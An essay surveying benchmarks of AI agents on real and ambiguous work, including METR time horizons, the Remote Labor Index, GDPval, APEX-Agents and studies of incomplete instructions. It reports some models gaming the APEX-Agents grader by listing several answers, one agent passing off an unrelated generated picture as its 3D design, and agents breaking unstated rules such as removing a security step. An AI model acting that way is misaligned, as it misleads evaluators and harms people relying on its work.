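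A more basic objection is that the method produces a straight line almost by itself. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once the researchers assume a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. Its author tried deriving horizons from the models' overall accuracy alone. It's fair to say that the exact shape of the trend tells us little, since the curve turns steady gains in accuracy into exponential growth. But the formula doesn't determine when models improve, and the line would have gone flat if they had stopped solving longer tasks in 2025.

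*WeirdML Time Horizons* found a similar trend on a different benchmark, with horizons doubling about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. This is weaker evidence than METR's because a language model estimated how long the tasks would take humans, but it shows that the trend doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks.

### Messier tasks

METR tried to measure how far its tasks differ from real work. Its researchers listed 16 features that tend to make real work harder, such as a limited resource, a situation that changes during the task, or a problem unlike familiar ones. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. METR's tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

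AI agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. In METR's regression, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. At that rate, a task with four more messy features would have a success rate of about 38% instead of 70%. Extending the trend to the research paper would predict almost certain failure, but there is no data at those scores, so we can't tell whether the trend continues that far.

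The researchers also split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and found that success rates had improved at similar speeds on both. They saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because METR itself considered these tasks closer to real work. He is right about the level of ability in early 2025, and someone who saw only the time-horizon chart could easily have overestimated how useful agents were. But the 30% figure doesn't separate messiness from length. If messier tasks also tend to be longer, some of the failures are due to length, which METR's regression takes into account.

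The similar rates of improvement matter more for forecasting. If time horizons on clean and messy work both double every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap between them means messy work is about a year behind, and a hundredfold gap means two years. If horizons on messy work double only every seven months, the gap keeps growing. METR's result favours a constant delay, but it covers only models released up to early 2025. Even the "messier" half of its task collection is still quite clean, since the collection averages 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and a computer could score every task in it.

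METR's researchers also read the records of 63 failed attempts, 31 by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, while o1 did this in only two. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures. o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information, both of which are common in ambiguous work.

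### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Automatic scoring can also give an agent credit for work that isn't ready to use. In August 2025 METR compared automatic scores with human reviews of the same work on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but the reviewers found none of it ready to use without changes. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests, and code that was badly formatted or hard to maintain.

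This is a larger drop than the messiness regression would predict. It also can't be expressed as a time horizon, because an agent that never succeeds has no task length at which it succeeds half the time. The study was small and used a model that is now old. Some of the faults are easy to fix, since a program can check formatting and the instructions can require documentation. It is harder to list everything a project's maintainers would object to, and they may not think of some objections until they see the code.

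The people METR timed had a similar disadvantage, because they were mostly outside contractors who had never seen the code before. When METR gave contractors some problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take an experienced employee between 17 minutes and an hour, so an agent with a five-hour horizon would save that employee much less than five hours on it.

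METR says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. That standard is reasonable for comparing models, since the agent also lacks context, but misleading for estimating how much of an employee's day AI could take over. Naam finds an even larger gap between METR's estimates and records from inside AI companies.

### Other kinds of work

Horizons also vary widely between fields. When METR applied its method outside software, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. At the end of 2025, the METR author who listed the method's limits put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons in these fields also grew exponentially, so progress was fast even where horizons were short.

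Tasks that involve using a computer by sight are fairly clear, such as "Move this file into that folder." AI was bad at these tasks largely because it had trouble seeing what was on the screen, so a short time horizon on them doesn't show that ambiguity is the obstacle.

Very clear instructions can also make an agent look more capable than its measured horizon suggests. Cotra points to agents that have built a web browser, written a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) and adapted a large game to a new system. These projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but much better than she would have expected from the agents' horizons. An agent can check a new compiler against thousands of existing programs, so it gets feedback at every step.

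Even within software, a task's length isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for models. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect how many hours it takes, didn't correlate with how often models succeeded. The METR author says he still doesn't know why.

#### Measuring money instead of time

Another METR test measures how much money is worth spending on AI before people become the better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls this amount an "expenditure horizon". METR tried the test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Contestants have improved the record many times, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

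The agents' expenditure horizons reached only the low thousands of dollars. METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of effort into the contest, so even $5,000 would be 2% of that. Agents working alone had contributed very little to the record.

The contest has an exact score and gives fast feedback, which makes it about as well-specified as research can be. Agents still became poor value once they had used up the easier ideas. This may be because finding the next improvement takes judgement about what to try, which researchers build up over years. If so, a task can have a clear test of success even when the way to achieve it is ambiguous.

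The result may already be out of date. METR tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not the stronger models that followed, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably, which should help in this kind of test. A large increase in the expenditure horizon with these models would be evidence that agents are getting better at choosing what to try.

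### Is 50% good enough?

Many critics object to the 50% threshold. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that only some of the first version of the chart made sense. A later article on his blog, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accepts that an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks is valuable to a programmer who checks everything, but says that unchecked commercial use requires a success rate of 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field.

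METR agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of at least 98%. It chose a 50% success rate mainly because that is the easiest to measure. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

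METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same rate (every 207 and 204 days in the 2025 paper). This supports the forecast less than it seems to, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and will grow at the same rate whenever β stays about the same. The curve also provides little information about rare failures, which matter most at a 99% success rate. An agent might handle ordinary tasks almost perfectly and still fail on an unusual one that the test doesn't include.

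Longer horizons also don't reduce human work in proportion. An agent whose horizon has doubled may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. The time-horizon test doesn't record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and correcting it, which researchers would need to know to work out the time saved.

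### Work with no clear finish

METR can add longer tasks and time more people, but it can't easily apply the method to fully ambiguous work, because timing a task requires a clear point at which it is finished. A person fixing the failing software test stops when the test passes. But one employee handling the checkout complaints might fix the postcode form in a day, while another might spend a month interviewing customers and redesigning the page, and both could reasonably say they had finished. The "human time" for the task, and any time horizon calculated from it, would then depend on the standard each person had set.

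Ambiguous work also usually involves other people. A manager might look at a first draft, change her mind about what she wants and send it back. The METR author asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. He says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks at that time involved going back and forth with a person.

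AI companies train their models on tasks that a computer can score. To avoid overstating how well models do at real work, METR's own computer-scored tasks would therefore have to be more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which the METR author acknowledges is hard. People could judge the results instead, though that is slower and the judges may disagree. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update includes some tasks judged by people, and models did worse on them than on coding tasks.

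## Tests built from paid freelance and professional projects

A computer scores most of METR's tasks, which rules out work like an advertisement or a floor plan. The Remote Labor Index covers such work by reusing projects that freelancers have already finished, mostly for paying clients. People judge whether an AI agent's version is as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. In October 2025 the best agent matched the freelancer's work on 2.5% of the projects. By summer 2026 the figure was about 16%.

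### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for an average of $41 each. After adding some work from elsewhere and discarding whatever was unsuitable, they had 240 projects, including animations, product designs, music, web games and data dashboards. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 29 hours and $633.

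The researchers left out work that requires physical labour, a team or conversations with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make the test easier for AI, since they remove many ambiguous tasks. But the researchers also left out most writing jobs, partly because AI could already do many of them, and that lowers the scores. The 2.5% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI could do.

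Each project consists of a brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files, and when the test launched, its instructions were not to ask questions. Three judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers first gave the judges a checklist for each project, but an agent's work could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

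The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that they were consistent, because almost all the AI work failed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more convincing. They re-examined all the AI work that the judges had passed. They also rechecked comparisons from 50 random projects and found no AI work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

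### Scores since launch

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the scores. The last column converts them into projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Allowing for sampling error across 240 projects, Fable 5's score could be from about 12% to 21%, and Manus's from about 1% to 5%. These ranges don't overlap, so the rise is too large to be explained by sampling error.

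Some reports, including *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder (Clark, 2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, so Fable 5 seems to have passed three of the remaining 22 projects later. Neither organisation appears to have published scores for the stronger models that followed, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

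The agents' working conditions also improved. Many of the agents tested at launch had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center gave scores under these conditions for only three new models, so the scores don't show how much the conditions would have helped an older model.

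Better conditions probably don't explain most of the rise, though. Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of setup, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

### An engagement ring, from brief to verdict

In one project, the client has an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The client supplies a reference photo and a table of specifications, and asks for a new 3D model of the ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

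Scale AI recounts that around the launch, one agent ignored the client's file and submitted two pictures from an image generator. The pictures looked amateurish, and the two rings didn't match.

Fable 5 did much better in July 2026, delivering a 3D model and a picture that are hard to fault at first glance. But on closer inspection, the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded, and the Center says a client would not accept the ring as finished work. The project therefore adds nothing to Fable 5's automation rate, just as it added nothing to the earlier agent's.

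To detect progress of this kind, the researchers also ask people which of two agents' versions is closer to acceptable. Newer models already did better than older ones on this measure when the test launched, even though all of them failed nearly every project.

### Ambiguity, or files and software?

Most of the failures at launch had little to do with ambiguity. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems in about 400 evaluations into four overlapping groups. About 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the request was for eight minutes, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed appearance between views.

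Many agents also couldn't check their own work, particularly when that meant looking at a building or playing a game. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on that 3D model. The client's brief had clearly asked for both a 3D model and a picture.

The researchers had also removed much of the ambiguity before the test began. The freelancers wrote their briefs after finishing the work, and the researchers asked them for anything that was missing. Each brief therefore contains what the freelancer needed to know, even if the freelancer originally needed several messages to learn it from the client.

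What counts as good work is still somewhat ambiguous. The ring brief doesn't describe the prongs, because a jeweller would know how to make them. As agents stop sending broken files, unwritten standards like this may cause a larger share of their failures. If files and software are still the main obstacle, scores should rise quickly as models get better at operating programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best yet at using a computer, so its score on the index would help test this.

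Longer projects don't seem to be harder for AI agents on the Remote Labor Index. The agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the human time increases, whereas on METR's tasks it falls. A time horizon would therefore be a poor summary of the Index's results. The Center gives music transcription as an example of work that a professional does quickly and AI still can't do, while models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

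### Why the same models score higher on GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other tests use professional work but give much higher scores. GDPval comes from OpenAI, and APEX-Agents from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create training data and tests for AI. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared all three for Epoch AI in February:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
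|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Freelancers' past projects | Written by experts in 44 occupations | Written by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers |
| Usual product | Video, images, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | People compare it with a professional's work | An AI applies a checklist |
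| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and chose occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a client's quote from a spreadsheet of prices. The 74% figure is for GPT-5.2 Pro. Judges preferred its work to the professional's on 60% of tasks and rated the two equal on 14%. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, has since run newer models on GDPval tasks, but it compares the models only with each other, so its results can't be used to update the 74% figure.

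APEX-Agents tests AI agents in simulated offices. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals from firms such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Latham & Watkins spent 5 to 10 days building each office. The 33 offices average more than 160 files each, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, and many of the files are irrelevant to the task. An agent might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal information under European law, using a file system that also holds another client's documents. The agent passes only if it meets every item on a checklist.

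GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, no more than 24% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though not at exactly the same settings. The type of work produced better explains the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since models are much stronger at text and spreadsheets than at video and 3D design. Missing information can't explain it, because both tests give the agent everything it needs. The choice of tasks also affects the scores, because the Remote Labor Index dropped most writing jobs and Mercor revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for models.

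An AI grader can also inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human judges on older AI models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed only 6.25%, though it still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. Mercor's grader has an easier task, because it mostly checks facts in written answers rather than opening 3D models, but AI models found a way to exploit it as well.

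### Looking for the missing instruction

In July 2026 Mercor found that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, because the grader checked only whether the correct answer appeared. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) describe a revised test of 240 tasks in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, which gives no credit for answering this way. They also rewrote unclear tasks so that each has a single correct answer that the agent can work out from the files.

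The best score on the revised test was 68.6% in September, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later reported 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Neither score can be compared with the 24% that *APEX-Agents* (2026) reported in January or the 30% from February. Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks raised scores overall, even with the penalty for hedging. This suggests that ambiguity had lowered scores, although the team also chose which tasks to keep.

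Of the three tests, the revised one gives the best evidence on how agents handle incomplete requests. Its requests often omit a detail, such as the firm's preferred accounting convention, that can be found in an email or an old document. The instructions tell agents that the files may contain such context. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the office's messages in 93% of its attempts, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Those two succeeded much more often when they did search, so they could use the missing detail once they found it. Since models released within months of each other differ so much, the failure to search may be a habit that developers can train away fairly easily rather than a lasting limit.

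Results also varied between attempts at the same task. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, solving 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. Other models would find the relevant message in one attempt and not look for it in the next.

### What a perfect score would mean

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on all three tests wouldn't show that AI can take over a whole job. In the tests, the agent gets one request, works alone and hands in one result. In most jobs, people talk with clients to work out what they want, get feedback on drafts, and keep the company's policies and other projects in mind. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score higher to change professional work in the way coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time delegating and checking.

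This is right about employees, but less so about freelancers. A client who hires someone on Upwork to make a logo is often buying exactly what the Remote Labor Index tests, and Brand and Burnham accept that a short, self-contained brief is more realistic for that kind of work. An agent that passed every project could replace much of that paid work if clients could write briefs as complete as the researchers'. Otherwise, somebody would still have to get the missing details from the clients.

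Evidence from late 2026 supports distinguishing these tests from a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### Two readings of the same index

When the Remote Labor Index came out, Scale AI concluded that the 97.5% failure rate did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. Nine months later, the score had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, doubling roughly every three months, and the Center for AI Safety called the increase rapid. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the level of performance and the second is about its rate of change. Anyone who had predicted slow progress from the launch result would have been badly wrong within a year.

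A sixfold rise can come from a much smaller improvement in the agents. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any one of them is bad. If an agent gets each part right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes about 3% of such projects. At 83% per part it completes 16%, and at 93% it completes 48%. Moderate, steady improvement can therefore look like almost no progress for a long time and then like a sudden jump.

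The same arithmetic is a reason to expect further large gains if agents keep improving at the parts they now get wrong. It also shows why 16% may be worth little to a client. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. Many projects cost less than $150, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the one good result in every six.

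## Experiments with incomplete instructions and unfamiliar tasks

Tests built from paid work differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell how much of a low score comes from ambiguity. A cleaner design gives a model the same task twice, once with complete instructions and once with some information missing or late. Models released in 2026 still do much worse with the incomplete version, although the drop varies a lot between tasks. But the best of them do very well at unfamiliar games that come without instructions, where they can find out what they need by acting.

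### The same instructions, all at once or in pieces

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks in programming, database queries, school mathematics and the use of software tools. The models got 91.7% right when each task came in a single message, but 55.4% when the same information came over several messages.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. The answer is five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers as soon as it knows Jay's speed and target will say three hours. It can correct itself when it learns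 about the melting, but models often relied too heavily on their early answers.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations and found that scores fell by an average of 39% when instructions were split across several messages. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. When the same pieces were listed in one message, models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Rewording may matter more in other settings, since *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that rewording the question causes much of the loss for some systems that answer questions from documents.

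Laban and colleagues also ran each task ten times to separate ability from reliability. They defined ability as the 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On the same instruction, a model's good and bad runs differed by 50 points on average. The models could therefore still do many of the tasks, but often failed when an early guess went wrong. But these measures somewhat overstate the role of reliability, because most of the tasks have right-or-wrong answers. A model that succeeds in six runs out of ten still gets a 90th-percentile score of 100, so its lower success rate shows up only as unreliability.

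Chen and colleagues' result is also a drop of about 40%, but it doesn't show that nothing has changed since 2025. Their eight models include several small ones, and they scored only the final answer, whereas Laban and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the model got the answer right. Two of the newer models did as follows:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, in pieces |
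|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |
| School mathematics | 95.2% | 76.7% | 95.2% | 65.0% |
| Using software tools | 86.5% | 41.3% | 95.2% | 51.0% |
| Database queries | 94.4% | 43.0% | 94.4% | 42.1% |
| All tasks | 93.0% | 63.0% | 95.4% | 61.1% |

Luna's programming performance barely dropped, which Chen and colleagues think may reflect recent progress in conversational coding. On the database tasks, five of the eight models got either 45 or 46 of the 107 right, which is odd because the five differ a lot in strength. The way the test splits or scores these tasks may be capping the results.

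A second rerun, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found smaller losses. Luna's average score fell by 14 points, compared with 30 in Chen and colleagues' data, partly because the second rerun includes a summarising task on which models lost little. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 19 points under the same conditions, so the gap has narrowed, but not by much for two years of progress. Both reruns predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

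#### Why models lose track

The model's own earlier replies are part of the cause. Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations after replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 51% of the failures but caused 15% of the successes to fail. Scores rose by 22 points on tool use and fell by 13 on programming, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. The average gain across all tasks was less than 3 points, so deleting the model's replies is not a general solution.

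Models also act on suggestions that the user has withdrawn. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a shopper wants four bags, considers buying two, and decides to stay with four. The right total is still $300, but a model may answer $150. A rejected change like this cut the average score from 55.4% to 47.4%. Even when the whole exchange was in a single message, the score fell from 91.7% to 84.2%.

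These failures may be fairly easy to fix. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail because they misread what the user wants, not because they can't do the task, and report that correcting for this recovers much of the lost performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a small model to wait for missing details and then answer as it would have answered the complete request. Its score on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. If the same training works on large models, developers can train away much of this gap. But in all of these tests, the user eventually supplies everything the model needs, which many real users don't.

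### Changing requirements in longer work

Agents that work with a user for hours have to deal with new and changed requirements. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who revealed a detail, changed a detail and switched to a related task, each twice in a conversation. The final request was always the original task, so its usual answer check still worked. Three successive OpenAI models show how performance changed (the first figure is for the complete request and the second for the changing one):

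| Task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98% → 82% | 99% → 83% | 99% → 80.5% |
| Database queries | 72% → 66% | 77% → 61% | 80% → 71% |
| Searching for information | 49% → 34% | 53% → 50% | 65% → 57% |
| Repairing software | 72% → 0% | 80% → 62% | 86% → 80% |

In search and software repair, the newer models improved at least as much on changing requests as on complete ones, but in mathematics they made no progress on changing requests. GPT-5.1's score of zero is misleading because the model often used up its limit of 100 actions per message before finishing. The software results also come from 50 tasks, so GPT-5.5's loss of 6 points represents only three tasks.

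*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses on harder software tasks. It adapted 75 tasks whose original instructions are long and detailed. A simulated user imitates a common type of developer, who starts with a short, vague request, inspects the code as it develops, and adds requirements until satisfied. The same tests score the final code whether the instructions come from the simulated user or are given in full at the start.

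Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with complete instructions and 26.7% with the vague user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only slightly, from 21.3% to 18.8%. Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6 therefore shrank from 29 percentage points to 8, about a quarter of its original size. This estimate is rough because it is based on 75 tasks, but few experiments measure so directly how much of a stronger model's advantage carries over from clear tasks to vague ones.

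The researchers had a model classify the causes of failure in 287 failed attempts, and in only 14% of the causes had the agent misread the user or made a bad assumption. About a third were ordinary programming mistakes, and another third were requirements that the user had stated but the agent later forgot. In a further 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, which is a fault in the test. The best agents' first plans, written after a vague opening request, already covered more than 80% of the hidden goals, and these agents lost most of their marks during the long process of building what the user wanted.

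### Missing goals, facts and rules

The effect of an incomplete request also depends on what it leaves out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context or the rules ambiguous or absent. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers), for 20,160 runs in total.

When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks agents finished fell by 57 percentage points. When the context was unclear, they used many more tokens, probably because they had to search through and compare possible sources. When the rules were unclear, they finished almost as often as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73 percentage points. Breaking the rules may be the most dangerous failure in practice, because the work looks finished. For example, an agent might fix the checkout page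 by removing the finance team's security step.

The 73 points overstate how badly the agents behaved. Huang and colleagues held the agents to the original rules even when they hadn't been told what those rules were. The study also had no human comparison group, and a new employee might have broken some of the same rules. The researchers left the agents' questions unanswered, too. They estimated that answers would have let the agents complete much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the rule violations.

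### Whether agents ask

Most agents rarely ask about missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for different kinds of simulated users, who left some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that asked for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 5%. Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

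In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), models are asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. They often choose a year and give a plausible number without telling the user there was a choice. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test of ten models, which found that they consistently asked for clarification too rarely and that this got worse as conversations went on.

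Asking good questions can make up for most of what instructions leave out. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model shortened 500 reports of software faults by removing details such as error messages. Agents then tried to fix the faults from the full report, from the short one, or from the short one with a simulated user who knew everything in the full report. The agents didn't ask the user questions unless explicitly told to interact. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached up to 80%, and the older Llama 3.1 70B only 54%.

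Most of the models found it harder to notice that information was missing. When asking was optional, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete reports from incomplete ones with 89% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 84%, and no other model in the study came close. The shortened reports were vaguer than most real ones, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. But Sonnet 4 could sometimes manage without the answers by exploring the code and reproducing the fault itself. An agent that can find missing information this way has less reason to ask for it.

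### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything would be useless too, since answering takes people's time. Suppose an agent is planning a morning's rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but there is a 5% chance that today it must be back by 10:00. If the agent plans for 11:40 and is wrong, the missed rides cost $200. It could plan for 10:00 instead, which adds $6 in fuel and driving time. Or it could ask the dispatcher, whose time costs $2, and plan for 10:00 only if necessary.

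| Choice | Cost if 11:40 is right (95%) | Cost if 10:00 is right (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 11:40 | $0 | $200 | $10.00 |
| Plan for 10:00 just in case | $6 | $6 | $6.00 |
| Ask | $2 | $8 | $2.30 |

Asking is clearly best here, but whether the agent asks depends on its own estimate of the chance of an early return. If it puts that chance at 0.5%, assuming 11:40 seems to cost only $1, so it won't ask. And if the dispatcher forgets to mention the early return 40% of the time, the expected cost of asking rises to about $6.20, and planning for 10:00 becomes slightly cheaper.

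An agent gains nothing by asking about a possible constraint that its best plan already meets, however likely that constraint is. For example, if the best plan brings Vehicle 2 back before 10:40, the agent doesn't need to ask whether the vehicle has to be back by then. A good agent has to work out which facts would change its plan before it knows whether they are true.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this ability with 43 planning tasks, including one like the example above. They calculated the value of each hidden fact as

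Δ = min over plans x of max{ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x)}

Here ℓ₀(x) is the loss from plan x if the fact is false, and ℓ₁(x) is the loss if it is true. A loss of 0 means the plan is the best possible, and a loss of 1 means nobody could carry it out. Δ is therefore the worst-case loss of the safest plan, and calculating it requires no probability estimates. In their version of the task, if an agent knows only the records, vehicle 1's early return has a Δ of 0.353 and vehicle 2's has a Δ of 0, although the two facts sound equally important.

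When four leading models received all the facts at the start, between 5% and 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for the facts, that share rose to between 58% and 98%. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones, so their questions only slightly favored what was relevant. They can plan well and know that their first plan will count, but they have trouble working out what to ask.

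The test's rules probably make the agents look worse than they would in an office. The person holding the facts answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "any other constraints?" gets no answer, whereas a helpful dispatcher would give one. Nobody measured how well human planners do under the same rule. The agents also recovered well after a rejection. In 79 sessions with real people answering, a smaller model's first plan was impossible in 33% of cases and its final plan in 8%.

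Those sessions also cast doubt on tests with simulated users, because real users are less forthcoming than the language models that usually play them. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Laban and colleagues likewise expect their own simulations to understate the problem.

### Games without instructions

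An agent can sometimes discover the goal without asking anyone. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple visual games with no stated rules or objective. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels add new objects and rules. The two earlier tests in the series used static puzzles with worked examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people took about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and 300 in the second.

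The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a human baseline. According to *VISTA* (2026), the agent gets full credit for matching the baseline, somewhat more for using fewer actions, and partial credit for using more. It gets no credit for an unfinished level. To set the baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The baseline therefore leaves out people who got stuck.

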